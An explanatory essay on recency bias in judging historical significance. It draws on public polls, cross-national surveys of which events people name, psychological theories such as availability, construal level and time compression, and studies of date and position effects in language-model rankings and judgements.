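# Recency bias in how people and language models judge the significance of events

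## What would it mean for recent events to be overrated?

Recency bias is the tendency to give an event more weight than its consequences justify because it is recent. Psychologists look for its causes in memory and in the way near things seem larger than distant ones. Historians encounter it when they ask which works, people and events a culture will keep treating as important (its canon). Computer scientists have begun to test for it in language models, which now rank documents, grade answers and make forecasts. Suspicion of the bias usually begins when people are asked to list the most important events in history and most of their answers lie close to the present. It is harder to establish whether they are mistaken, partly because "important" means several things and partly because the recent past may deserve some of its extra weight.

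A British poll from August 2002 is a good test case. The UK History Channel asked 1,000 people to pick the most important event in the last hundred years of British history from a list of ten (UPI, 2002). The death of Princess Diana, five years earlier, came first with 22%, ahead of the start of the Second World War (21%) and women winning the vote (15%). On a second list, of world events, 41% chose the attacks of September 11, then less than a year old, and 19% chose the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Nick Barrett, a historian who advised the channel, called the result "pretty shocking" and attributed it to personal experience and moving images.

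Some of these results are less surprising than they first appear. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error on a gap like the one between Diana and the war is about two points, so another sample could easily have reversed the order. Events from before 1950 took 45% of the British vote, against 31% for the two events from 1997 and 1998. The pollsters had also built part of the skew into the world list, where five of the ten events fell within the previous fourteen years. Respondents chose one of those five 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice, and September 11 alone accounts for the excess. *Queen of Hearts or slowly fading icon?*, in the Irish Times, still reported that the poll put Diana's death above the outbreak of the war, although 78% of respondents had chosen an event other than her death.

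### Wrong about what?

Even if the gap had been twenty points and the list perfectly fair, the ranking could still be wrong under one meaning of "important" but not under another.

If significance means consequences so far, the voters who ranked Diana's death first were mistaken. By 2002 the war that began in 1939 had killed tens of millions of people, split Europe for four decades and hastened the end of the British empire. Diana's death had led to a stricter press code and made the monarchy more anxious about public feeling.

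Consequences still to come raise a different problem, because nobody can record them yet. The philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens and writes it all down. In 1618 the Chronicler could record the incident in Prague that set off the Thirty Years War, but could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody yet knew how long the fighting would last. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper on the argument, accepts this but denies that it sets history apart, since biologists also can only tell long afterwards that a split in a population was the start of a new species. The paper also argues that this has little practical importance, because everyone already knows to wait when a matter is undecided. I think it does matter for rankings of events, because people don't wait. The respondents who chose September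 11 in August 2002, seven months before the invasion of Iraq, were partly forecasting the attacks' consequences. Even if their forecast was bad, it was not a misreading of the record.

Another possible standard is the judgment of later historians, who have seen more of an event's consequences and sometimes have concepts that contemporaries lacked. *What did Danto show?* gives the example of Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick, who searched a Welsh valley for fossils in 1831 and walked past scored rocks and moraines left by a glacier, which Darwin later thought were obvious. Pollsters sometimes ask the public to predict historians' judgment. In a 2022 survey for the Wolfson History Prize, which Educate Magazine covered in *COVID-19 will overshadow climate change and Brexit in future history books*, 41% of Britons expected future historians to care most about the pandemic, 22% about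 climate change and 11% about Brexit. Historians' judgment is good evidence of what an event changed, but it isn't conclusive, because their own time and country can influence it.

Finally, an event can be important to the person judging. *Collective Memory from a Psychological Perspective* (Hirst, Yamashiro and Coman, 2018) reviews surveys in which each generation picks out events from its own late adolescence and early adulthood. Americans then in their mid-sixties chose the Vietnam War, and their parents chose the Second World War. Answers also vary with politics. When Change Research (2026) asked US registered voters to choose the event of greatest impact in the past two decades, 41% of all respondents and 66% of Democrats picked the election and re-election of Donald Trump. Someone who says that Diana's death was the public event that mattered most in their own life is not making a historical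 error.

Schoolchildren mix these senses. *Significance in history* (Cercadillo, 2000) identifies five types of reason that pupils aged 12 to 17 in England and Spain gave for calling an event significant: contemporary, causal, pattern, symbolic, and present or future. The least developed answers showed no notion of importance or gave only contemporary reasons, while more developed ones set out criteria and drew on several types.

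Calling recent events overrated requires a single definition of significance. The useful one is how much an event changes what comes after it, counting its consequences so far and those still to come. How well people remember an event and how strongly they feel about it are separate quantities that may or may not correlate with its significance.

This definition needs a correction, because Kahane argues in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that causal impact alone cannot make a thing important. He imagines a device that lets us shift the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. Its effects would be enormous but unimportant, because they would make no outcome better or worse. On his view, importance is the difference something makes to value within some domain, compared with other things in that domain. The death of Franz Ferdinand was bad in itself, but nearly all its historical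 importance comes from the upheaval it caused. So only changes that affect how well things go count towards significance. Because importance is comparative, it can also change when other things do. Kahane remarks that the playwright Ben Jonson would have been far more important had Shakespeare died very young, even if Jonson's own influence had been the same. Similarly, an old event can fall in a ranking because something more important has happened since, even if nobody has become biased.

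### Why a skewed list does not show a bias

Recency skew means that answers cluster on recent events, and recency bias is one possible cause. Simple algebra shows how much the two can differ.

Let *S* be the true weight of an event, that is, its significance, and let *t* be its temporal distance, the number of years between the event and the moment of judgement. (Distance as people feel it can differ from the calendar, but years will do here.) Suppose that the judged weight *J* is the true weight times some function of distance:

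*J* = *S* × *d*(*t*)

The judges have a recency bias if *d* falls as *t* grows, and none if *d* is flat. The steeper the fall, the stronger the bias. As an invented example, suppose people give events from 5, 40 and 80 years ago judged weights of 60, 30 and 10. Here are four explanations of this heavy skew, with *d* set to 1 for the newest event.

| Explanation | *d* at 5, 40 and 80 years | True weights *S* |
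|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1, 1, 1 | 60, 30, 10 |
| Moderate recency bias | 1, 1/2, 1/6 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Strong recency bias | 1, 1/4, 1/20 | 60, 120, 200 |
| Bias towards the old | 1, 1.5, 2 | 60, 20, 5 |

Every row multiplies out to 60, 30 and 10. In the third row, the oldest event was really the most significant by a wide margin. In the fourth, the judges overrate the distant past, yet the list still gives more weight to recent events. Because the list has only one number per event and the formula needs two, any positive function *d* can be made to fit by dividing *J* by *d* to get the true weights.

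Real polls give less information than this, because they usually record first choices and not weights. If all thousand respondents in 2002 had privately given the war a weight of 100 and Diana's death 101, the poll would have shown 100% for Diana. Factors other than distance can also distort a judgement. In YouGov's *The large majority of the public say things are worse now* (2024), Britons named in their own words the most significant historical event of the past 25 years. The pandemic got 26%, September 11 got 24%, and the 2008 financial crisis got 2%, although it was seven years more recent than the attacks. A function that falls with distance cannot by itself explain the gap between the attacks and the crisis. Either the attacks changed far more than the crisis did, or vividness affects the judgement and the formula has no term for it.

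### Three ways of looking for the bias

The most common design is the nomination study, a survey in which respondents freely name the events or people they think most important. These surveys now cover dozens of countries. They measure recency skew well but hardly measure recency bias, for the reason just given, and their results vary with the question. In August 2026, Change Research asked voters to choose among options for "the past two decades", and 19% chose September 11, which happened before that period. A month later, Ipsos asked US adults an open question about the most important historic events of their lifetimes, and about half named the attacks, according to AP's *Sept. 11 ranks among the most historic events in many Americans' lifetimes* (2026).

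The skew can disappear in other formats. In Gallup's *World War II Rated Most Important Event of 20th Century*, Americans rated each of 18 events separately, and the top five all dated from 1964 or earlier. The British Council (2024) reported a poll on the most significant UK cultural moment of the last 90 years in which the founding of the National Health Service in 1948 beat the 2022 funeral of Queen Elizabeth II by 42% to 29%. A strong, general recency bias seems unlikely to have shaped those answers, though people rating events one by one may be repeating what they learned at school.

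A date-label test does not require knowing *S*. The experimenter changes only the date attached to a text and records whether the judgement changes. Because the text is the same, *S* cancels in the ratio of the two scores. If a passage scores 40 with this year's date and 30 with a date twenty years earlier, then *d*(0)/*d*(20) is 4/3, whatever the passage is really worth. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) applied the method to models that rank search results, where website owners have long exploited signals of recency. The test isolates the response to a date on a text, which is quite different from a judgement about the Second World War. A preference for the newer text is also quite reasonable when the answer to a question changes over time.

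The remaining design compares early judgements with later ones. If people in 2002 overrated Diana's death because it was recent, its advantage over the outbreak of war should shrink as both events recede. Whether it does depends on the shape of *d*. Diana's death was 5 years in the past in 2002 and the outbreak of war 63; in 2052 the distances will be 55 and 113 years. If *d* falls with the square root of distance, recency multiplies Diana's weight relative to the war's by about 3.5 in 2002 but only about 1.4 in 2052, so waiting removes most of the distortion. If *d* instead falls by a constant percentage each year, the relative advantage depends only on the 58 years between the events, and waiting corrects nothing. Hirst and colleagues note that people's recall of US presidents follows the power-function curves familiar from laboratory studies of forgetting, and a square root is a power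 function. This hints at the first case, but judged significance may not follow the same curve as recall.

This design can detect a recency bias only if the early judges ranked new events against old ones. If all the events happened in the same year, they share the same *d*, and a disagreement between early and late rankings shows only that contemporaries misjudged *S*.

### How a language model comes to judge anything

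Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers after each prediction. The model predicts using attention, a mechanism that, according to MIT News, lets each token draw selectively on related ones. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers to turn it into an assistant.

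A language model's knowledge of 1939 comes from what people have written about it. The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. An event from the month before the cutoff has only a few weeks of news coverage, while the Second World War has decades of books and articles. One might therefore expect a model working from memory to favour older, much-discussed events, the reverse of what the 2002 poll seemed to show in people.

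Developers use retrieval to give a model information from after its training cutoff. A program fetches documents, such as news articles, and gives them to the model along with the question. Companies and researchers also use large language models (LLMs) as judges that decide which of two texts is better or more relevant. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* lists ranking, classification and panels of judges among the uses, in fields such as hiring, health and law. A document's date can affect whether the program picks it and how the model weighs it.

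### The last item and the latest item

An order effect is extra weight given to whatever comes last in a list or text, regardless of its date. Psychologists often call this a recency effect, which is easily confused with recency bias. Extra weight on whatever comes first is called primacy. A juror who gives extra weight to the final witness shows an order effect even if that witness described the oldest event in the case.

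Someone who updated beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, would reach the same belief whatever order the evidence came in. People's beliefs do depend on the order, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) credits the classic demonstration to Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, who found both recency and primacy. The effect depends largely on when people form the judgement. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, gave auditors mixed evidence. In one experiment, its order mattered only when the auditors revised their view after each piece, not when they judged once at the end. In another, the order mattered in both cases.

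In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (2026), Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths varied whether language models were asked for a judgement during the evidence or only after it. The timing changed the models' order effects in the opposite direction from people's, and the effects were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. A procedure that reduces order effects in people therefore may not reduce them in models.

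Other tests of models have mostly found primacy. *Lost at the End* (2026) varied the position of the one passage that held the answer among ten retrieved passages. A model that reads both images and text answered correctly 45.2% of the time with that passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same evidence at four positions among neutral filler. In four of the set-ups, the evidence changed the model's stated belief most when it came first.

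Longer reasoning may reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which reason at length before answering are almost immune to it. Longer reasoning doesn't always prevent the bias, though, since the model Qwen3 gave more weight to early evidence both with and without extended reasoning.

These results matter for recency bias because an event's position often depends on its date, as in timelines that put the newest event last and news feeds that put it first. A model given ten articles in date order may favour the newest because of its date or its position, or it may favour the oldest for similar reasons, and the two effects may partly mask each other. Separating them requires an experiment that shuffles the articles but keeps their dates unchanged.

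## Which events do people name as the most important in history?

People mostly name wars and political upheavals since 1900, along with the founding of their own state. The psychologist James Liu and colleagues in other countries found this in a series of studies that asked people to name important historical events and figures. The first, published in 2005, used data from the 1990s and covered six Asian and six Western samples. More than two-thirds of the events and people named came from the previous hundred years. *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (Liu, Paez and colleagues, 2009) repeated the exercise in twelve new countries: China, India, Indonesia, East Timor, Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Hungary, Turkey, Spain, Portugal and Brazil.

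About 1,600 university students filled in a two-page survey between October 2003 and 2006. They were first asked to name five people born in the last 1,000 years who had had "the most impact, good or bad, on World History", and to say how much they admired each one. They were then asked to imagine giving a seminar on world history and to list the seven events they would teach as the most important.

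On average, 72% of the events and 78% of the persons that students named belonged to the twentieth or twenty-first century. The share for events ranged from 62% in Russia to 96% in East Timor. The Second World War ranked first in ten of the twelve countries, and the share of students who named it ranged from 40% in Brazil to 100% in Ukraine. Turkish students ranked the First World War above it, which makes sense because Turkey was neutral in the second war and emerged from the collapse of the Ottoman Empire after the first. War and other collective violence accounted for 48% of all events named, and other political events for 27%. Among persons, George W. Bush, then the US president, made the top ten in seven countries, as many as Albert Einstein and more than anyone else except Hitler. In Brazil, 13% of students named the racing driver Ayrton Senna.

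The two shares are not quite comparable because the 1,000-year limit applied only to the question about people. Liu and colleagues set it to keep religious figures from dominating the answers, and excluding Jesus and the Buddha raised the last century's share. Some students ignored the limit, with 28% of the Indonesians naming Muhammad and 10% of the Chinese naming Confucius. Since the question about events had no limit, its 72% is the better measure of the skew toward recent history, though it does not measure bias.

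### Why China, India and East Timor?

Liu and colleagues chose some countries to test particular explanations. China and India are the oldest continuous civilisations, and the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede had described Chinese-influenced societies as unusually long-term in outlook. If people's view of history depends on their civilisation, students in these countries should have named older events than students elsewhere.

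None of the top ten events in India was older than the First World War. The Chinese list had three earlier events (the Industrial Revolution, colonisation and the Opium War), which Liu and colleagues link to the modern state's account of its origins. The founding of the People's Republic in 1949 came second in China with 48%, and independence came third in India with 42%. People apparently treat the founding of their present state as a world event, and most present states are less than 200 years old. Favouring one's own country's history therefore produces some recency skew by itself.

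The very old events on the lists support this reading, because most of them belong to a national story. A third of the Russian students named the Christianisation of Russia in 988, and 28% named the battle of Kulikovo in 1380. In Turkey, 35% named the Ottoman conquest of Istanbul in 1453, and in Hungary, 24% named the ninth-century Magyar conquest of the country.

The skew was strongest of all in East Timor, where it should have been weaker if history lessons produced it. The country had become independent only in 2002, and repression and civil conflict had repeatedly interrupted the students' education. Much of the official history they had learned was discredited because it came from Indonesia, the former occupier. Yet 56% named the Iraq War, more than any other event, and 64% named Osama bin Laden among the five most influential people of the millennium, while Hitler missed the top ten.

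The attacks of September 11, 2001 are further evidence that schoolbooks aren't the only cause. They appeared in nine of the twelve top tens, and the Iraq War, which began in 2003, appeared in eight. Both were too recent for the textbooks these students had used, so the students must have learned of them from the news and other people. This doesn't rule out schooling as the *primary* cause, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does. Schools could still account for much of the skew, because 62% of the persons named belonged to the twentieth century and only 16% to the twenty-first, and the world wars are standard textbook material.

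Liu and colleagues also suggest that heavy news coverage is not enough to put an event on the list, because the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 appeared only in the top tens of India and Indonesia, which it had struck. But data collection began in 2003, and people who answered before the tsunami could not have named it. The French Revolution fell from eight top tens in the 1990s survey to three in the later one, which Liu and colleagues read as a change in how the world sees its past. However, the two surveys covered entirely different countries, so the fall may reflect who answered.

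Students favoured Western events and people in a way that dates cannot explain. European students gave only about 15% of their nominations for people to those from outside Europe and North America. Students in non-Western countries gave 53% of theirs to Westerners and almost never named anyone from a neighbouring country. Closeness in place and culture seems to matter as well as recency, though the power of the countries involved matters too.

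### The last three generations

*Content analysis of living historical memory around the world* (Choi, Liu and colleagues, 2021) analysed a much larger survey, of adults of all ages rather than students. In December 2018 and January 2019, 22,363 people in 39 societies answered online. The survey asked them for three historic events, from the lifetimes of people they know or have known, that had the greatest impact on their own country.

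The question excludes the distant past, so the answers show how people weigh events within living memory (here, the past 80 to 100 years) but not how they weigh the last century against earlier ones. At least 5% of respondents named the Second World War in 13 societies, September 11 in 10, and the founding of the nation (or, in South Africa, the arrival of democracy in 1994) in 12. People named founding events mostly in Asia and Africa, and the highest share was in Morocco, where 32% named independence.

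Six societies had both the war and the attacks among their common answers:

| Society | Second World War | September 11 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 45% |
| Canada | 17% | 24% |
| Australia | 15% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 29% | 12% |
| Italy | 21% | 7% |
| Sweden | 14% | 5% |

Each event is the same distance in the past in every row, but the order reverses halfway down, so the date alone can't explain why Americans choose the attacks so often. Respondents were judging impact on their own country, and the attacks changed the United States more than they changed Sweden. The figures also understate how many people would recognise either event as important, because a third of participants gave no answer that the researchers could count as historical.

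### First, latest and Lincoln

Even within one country's history, memory does not fade evenly with distance in time. The psychologists Henry Roediger and Andrew DeSoto showed this for US presidents, in research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Faded Memories*. Groups of college students in 1974, 1991 and 2009 wrote down as many presidents as they could on a numbered sheet, in order if possible.

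All three groups of students remembered the first few presidents and the most recent nine or ten. They also remembered Abraham Lincoln and his two successors, Andrew Johnson and Ulysses Grant, but did poorly on nearly all the others. When Roediger and DeSoto tested Millennials, Generation X and Baby Boomers in 2014, the three generations showed almost the same pattern of recall, which also resembled the students' pattern.

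The passage of time alone can't explain Lincoln's peak, because he died in 1865 and people still remember him better than presidents who served decades later. Presidents from the same period also fade at different rates. Roediger and DeSoto estimated that Harry Truman, Lyndon Johnson and Gerald Ford are being forgotten fastest, while John F. Kennedy, Johnson's immediate predecessor, is likely to be remembered longer. What a president did, or how he died, evidently affects how long people remember him.

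These participants were not asked which presidents were important. Presidents also come in a fixed order, so the good recall of the earliest and most recent ones may partly be an order effect, as with any memorised list. The results still bear on nomination studies, because someone who cannot recall James K. Polk will not nominate him, however much territory the United States gained during his presidency.

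### The events of one's own youth

The finding that older Americans chose the Vietnam War and their parents chose the Second World War is usually associated with the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott, who published *Generations and Collective Memories* in 1989. Based on their work, Liu and colleagues expected older adults to give the Cold War more weight than students did.

The youth effect and recency bias are hard to tell apart in a sample of students. People aged 20 are in their formative years now, so both tendencies favour recent events. For people aged 80, the youth effect favours events from about six decades ago, while recency bias still favours recent ones. If youth is the main cause of the recency skew, a general sample should therefore show less of it than a student sample. In the 2005 study, Liu's team found little difference between students and a general sample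 in Taiwan. This is some evidence against youth as the main cause, though it comes from only one place.

Jonathan Koppel and Dorthe Berntsen, psychologists in Denmark, found that people also expect important events to happen in youth. The New Republic reports that they asked 200 American adults to picture an infant and guess how old that person would be at the time of the public event they would consider the most important of their lifetime. About 80% picked an age between 11 and 30. This could be a good prediction, since people do tend to choose events from their youth.

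The second experiment asked when the most important public event of the infant's lifetime would actually take place. The answers followed a similar pattern, but this time they are hard to defend, because the timing of wars and revolutions does not depend on one person's age. If important events were spread evenly over an 80-year life, the most important one would fall between the ages of 11 and 30 about a quarter of the time. Koppel suggests that people generalise from their private lives, in which marriage and children tend to come in early adulthood.

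The age from which people remember public events most vividly may depend on their country. *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* (Yao, Multhaup and Salter, 2025) cites research in which Western participants most vividly recalled events from when they were 10 to 19, and Chinese participants recalled events from when they were 30 to 39.

### After the murder of George Floyd

Current events can also change which parts of the past people name. In *Malleable national collective memories among Black and White Americans*, Cyr and Hirst (2024) asked participants in four studies to name the five "most important" events in US history. Black participants named more events connected with race, while White participants named more of the traditional founding events.

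After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, mentions of race-relevant events rose temporarily, while mentions of the founding events stayed stable. Neither the Fourth of July nor a brief reminder of the participants' identity produced a comparable shift.

The murder and the protests probably made race-relevant events easier to recall for a while. The events themselves are unlikely to have gained and then lost significance in so short a time. Such a shift does not necessarily make the listed events more recent, since a race-relevant event can be as old as the abolition of slavery. Present concerns can bring old events to mind as well as crowd them out, and the stability of the founding events suggests that part of the list hardly changes.

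### What if people had a list in front of them?

All these open questions are limited because people can name only what they recall at that moment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that asking about persons first may have reminded students of Hitler and so led more of them to name the Second World War. They recommend a test with a fixed list.

Techio, Bobowik and colleagues, in *Social representations of history, wars and politics*, ran one with 1,179 university students in Argentina, Brazil, Peru, Portugal, Spain, Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde. The students rated the importance of 40 events from 1 to 7. The list contained events that had reached the top ten in at least two of the earlier samples, plus others that people had rarely named, such as the Thirty Years War and the invention of the printing press. These are the average ratings for the Industrial Revolution and twelve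 wars, revolutions and conflicts:

| Event | Began | Importance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 18th century | 6.24 |
| Second World War | 1939 | 5.94 |
| First World War | 1914 | 5.70 |
| French Revolution | 1789 | 5.58 |
| American War of Independence | 1770s | 5.23 |
| Iraq War | 2003 | 5.06 |
| Israel–Palestine conflict | 20th century | 4.77 |
| Russian Revolution | 1917 | 4.71 |
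| Vietnam War | 1950s | 4.68 |
| American Civil War | 1861 | 4.23 |
| Thirty Years War | 1618 | 4.19 |
| Sino-Japanese War | 1930s | 3.91 |
| Opium War | 19th century | 3.86 |

The Industrial Revolution ranked above both world wars in this study. Brazil, Portugal and Spain also took part in the 2009 study, where students had to name events themselves, and the results there were different. In Brazil, 40% of students named the Second World War and 20% named the Industrial Revolution. In Portugal, the figures were 72% and 20%. In Spain, the Industrial Revolution was not in the top ten.

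Techio and colleagues explain the difference by noting that recall and recognition work differently. Recall favours vivid events that the news and films keep repeating, and wars are easier to picture than a slow change in how people make cloth and iron. Recognition relies more on general knowledge. The ratings are also only weakly related to date. Across the twelve wars, revolutions and conflicts, the rank correlation between date and importance is about 0.15, where 1 would mean that students rated every later event higher and 0 would mean no relation. Gallup's ratings of individual events show a similar pattern.

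Some of the skew remains, however. The students rated the Iraq War, then a few years old, above the Russian Revolution, which led to the Soviet Union and decades of communist rule across much of the world. This is the most plausible case of recency bias in the table, though some students may have been guessing at the war's future consequences. A list also doesn't ensure that students know the events they are rating. The Thirty Years War devastated Germany but scored 4.19, close to the "somewhat important" midpoint that a student who had never heard of it might also have circled.

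Rating also has a drawback, because people can call every event important without choosing among them. A fixed list can also reflect its compilers' bias. Western events averaged 5.36 and non-Western ones 4.25, with the widest gap in Guinea-Bissau. But the non-Western events were mostly Asian, and the list contained almost nothing from African history. The full list, the World History Survey, has since gone to students in more than 40 countries, and Victoria University of Wellington's *World History Survey* (2009) reports no universal dimensions in how they perceive events.

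The events people name also depend on the period they are asked about. Techio and colleagues describe a 2006 study by the psychologist James Pennebaker and others that asked about the last 1,000 years, the last 100 and the last 10. Three of the ten leading events of the millennium came from its final century, and three of the ten leading events of the century came from its final decade. At least four of the leading events of the decade came from the year before the survey. The latest tenth of each period therefore supplied at least three leading events, where an even spread would give it one.

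If nominations per year fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the time since the event, they would produce roughly this result. The latest tenth of any period would then hold about 32% of them (the square root of 0.1), whether the period lasted ten years or a thousand. A fixed percentage decline each year would not fit, because a rate steep enough to match the ten-year answers would put nearly all the hundred-year answers in the last decade. Three rounded counts are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, but they fit the power functions that psychologists find in forgetting. They also suggest that asking explicitly about a thousand years prompts people to name older events, since in Liu and colleagues' study more than half of every country's list dated from after 1900.

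The best controlled evidence on how a question's wording affects the answers comes from Yao and colleagues, who in 2022 randomly assigned 862 Americans and 686 Chinese participants to one of three questions about their country's past. Among the events Americans listed, 66% were positive when the question asked for events that had shaped the nation, 52% when it asked for events every citizen should remember, and 28% when it asked for events from the past year and from ten or more years ago. The Chinese figures were 92%, 74% and 79%.

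Yao and colleagues measured how positive the events were but not how old they were, so their results do not show how much a question's wording changes the dates of the events people name. But participants clearly named different events from the same national past depending on the question. The third group's negativity may also come partly from the dates built into its question, because the group spent half its time on the previous year, when the pandemic was still under way.

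## Why do events close to us seem larger?

Most of the mechanisms that psychologists have proposed began as explanations of how people guess frequencies, plan for next year or sense the passing of time, not of how they judge history. Any of them could produce a recency skew by changing which events people remember, how distant those events feel or how much weight people give them, but only a change in weight would be a recency bias.

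### What comes to mind first

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term *availability* for a shortcut in which people estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names and then said whether it contained more men or more women. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

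Judging things by how easily they come to mind usually works, because common things are easier to recall. But recent things are also easier to recall, so last year's events have an advantage when a pollster asks an open question. This would help explain why the Industrial Revolution does so much better when people choose from a fixed list than when they name events themselves.

The weak point in this explanation is that Tversky and Kahneman's listeners judged frequency, while someone who names the Second World War is judging importance. Availability explains a biased ranking only if people also treat ease of recall as a sign of importance. That would be understandable, since consequential events get more books and anniversaries, but the names experiment did not test it and varied fame rather than date.

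People also don't use the shortcut for everything. *Event as the central construal of psychological time in humans* (Stojić and Nadasdy, 2024) reviews evidence that young children judge how long something lasted by how many events they can recall from it. Between the ages of 4 and 10, they shift to a method closer to checking a clock at intervals.

### Essence and detail

*Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003), a paper on construal level theory, proposes that people think of a distant event in terms of a few abstract features that seem to capture its essence, and of a near one in terms of concrete and incidental details. Someone might think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but think about what to wear and how to get there if the wedding is tomorrow. The theory also covers distance in space, social distance (how unlike oneself someone is) and likelihood.

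Trope and Liberman claim that distance makes people give more weight to the essence of an event and less to its details, not that near things seem bigger. Helping a stranger should therefore seem more attractive a year ahead than tomorrow, when people picture handing over a dollar in the subway late at night. Cheating should seem worse from a distance, because up close people picture only a glance at a neighbour's exam.

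Applied to importance, the theory can favour old events. Let *E* be the importance an event gets from its essence, *D* the importance it gets from its details, and *w* the share of attention that goes to the essence. Then

judged importance = *w* × *E* + (1 − *w*) × *D*

where *w* rises with distance. With invented values of *E* and *D*, and *w* at 0.3 up close and 0.8 from far away, the two events from the 2002 British poll change places:

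| Event | *E* | *D* | Judged up close | Judged from far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the Second World War | 90 | 30 | 48 | 78 |
| Death of Princess Diana | 20 | 80 | 62 | 32 |

The war seems larger as time passes and Diana's death seems smaller, so no single function *d*(*t*) describes both. The theory predicts a recency bias only for events that seem significant because of their details, such as the flowers and the televised funeral, and predicts that events that matter for abstract reasons will seem larger with time.

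That account of how judgements mature would be attractive if its first step held up. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested that step in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. The part on time repeated an experiment with 32 participants that Liberman and Trope published in 1998. People imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house".

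In the original study, people who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions than people who imagined tomorrow, by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect. In the replication the difference was 0.08, with an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. When Calderon and colleagues left out people who misremembered which date they had been asked to imagine, the estimate stayed at 0.08 but its margin of error now included zero. Distance in space (0.04) and likelihood (0.03) had no detectable effect.

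Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect. People described the actions of someone similar to themselves more abstractly than those of someone less similar, by 0.27 standard deviations. The abstract descriptions also sounded nicer, and people apparently chose them for that reason when describing someone they felt close to. The effect disappeared after a correction for how nice the descriptions sounded.

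A weak experiment probably doesn't explain the failure. In separate checks, people felt that "next year" was further away than "tomorrow" by about a full standard deviation, and scores on the questionnaire change strongly when researchers tell people directly to think abstractly. Earlier studies were weaker. A typical one had about 70 participants, which gave it around a 5% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.08, no better than the rate of false alarms.

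Calderon and colleagues used only one questionnaire, which covers the difference between why and how people do things but not everything the theory means by abstraction, so their result might reflect an unlucky choice of measure. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate project, somewhat eases that concern. It repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

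Most of the experiments concern the future, which makes them harder to apply to judgements of history. In *Association between abstraction level and time*, Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023) measured how quickly people sorted words when "far in time" shared a response key with "abstract". They found the expected link for words about the future, but it was largely absent for words about the past. This partly fits Trope and Liberman's explanation of why people think about distant events more abstractly, which is that they usually learn the details of a future event only as it approaches. With past events, people learn the details first and forget them later.

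### The shrinking decades

Equal stretches of time seem shorter the further away they lie. The simplest rule for this is logarithmic. If *t* is the number of years since an event and *F* is how far away it feels, then

*F* = *k* × ln(*t*)

where *k* only sets the unit. (The rule breaks down at zero years, and adding 1 to *t* repairs it.) Under this rule equal *ratios* feel equal, so the step from 5 years ago to 10 feels as long as the step from 40 to 80.

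The world wars broke out 25 years apart, in 1914 and 1939. The Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, also 25 years apart. As of 2026, the wars began 112 and 87 years ago, and the later events happened 37 and 12 years ago. On a logarithmic scale, the felt gap is ln(112/87), or 0.25, for the wars and ln(37/12), or 1.13, for the later events, so the gap between the wars feels less than a quarter as long.

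It is uncertain how strong the compression is. *It's All in the Past* (Aksentijevic and Treider, 2016) reviews older measurements in which felt distance grew as a power of time, with an exponent of 0.43 for very long intervals and about 0.9 for somewhat shorter ones. An exponent of 1 would mean no compression. With 0.43, the gap between the wars would feel a little over two-fifths as long as the later gap. Aksentijevic and Treider think that a single curve, probably logarithmic, could fit both findings, with remote events so compressed that people can hardly tell them apart.

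Compression could skew people's choices towards recent events without any judgement of importance. On the logarithmic rule, the period from 1 to 10 years ago feels as long as the period from 10 to 100 years ago. Someone who tried to cover the last century fairly by picking events at even intervals of felt time would take half of them from the last decade. In the survey by Pennebaker and others, the share from the final decade was smaller, at three in ten.

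To get from compression to a recency *bias* requires another assumption, namely that events lose weight as they come to feel more distant. Suppose they lose a fixed percentage with each unit of felt distance, at a rate *a*. Then

*d*(*t*) = e^(−*aF*) = e^(−*ak* ln *t*) = *t*^(−*ak*)

which is a power function. If *ak* happens to be one half, *d* is 1 divided by the square root of *t*, the curve that roughly fits Pennebaker's three counts. People who discounted steadily in felt time would seem, on the calendar, to treat the recent past harshly and the remote past gently: an event would lose 68% of its weight between its first and tenth years, and only 5% between its ninetieth and hundredth. Research on future rewards finds a similar shape. Trope and Liberman report that the value people place on a reward falls steeply at first as the delay grows, and then more slowly.

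The derivation shows that compression could explain the curve, but measurements of felt distance alone do not show that people give less weight to events that feel distant. An event's prominence may also affect how distant it feels. Aksentijevic and Treider cite experiments in which people judged events that they remembered better to be closer in time. If an event feels recent because it is memorable, its felt distance can't explain its prominence.

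### Is next month closer than last month?

Caruso, Van Boven and colleagues (2013) argued in *The Temporal Doppler Effect* that future events seem closer than past events equally far away in time. People experience themselves as moving through time, so future events seem to approach while past events recede. An approaching event seems closer, much as an approaching siren sounds higher.

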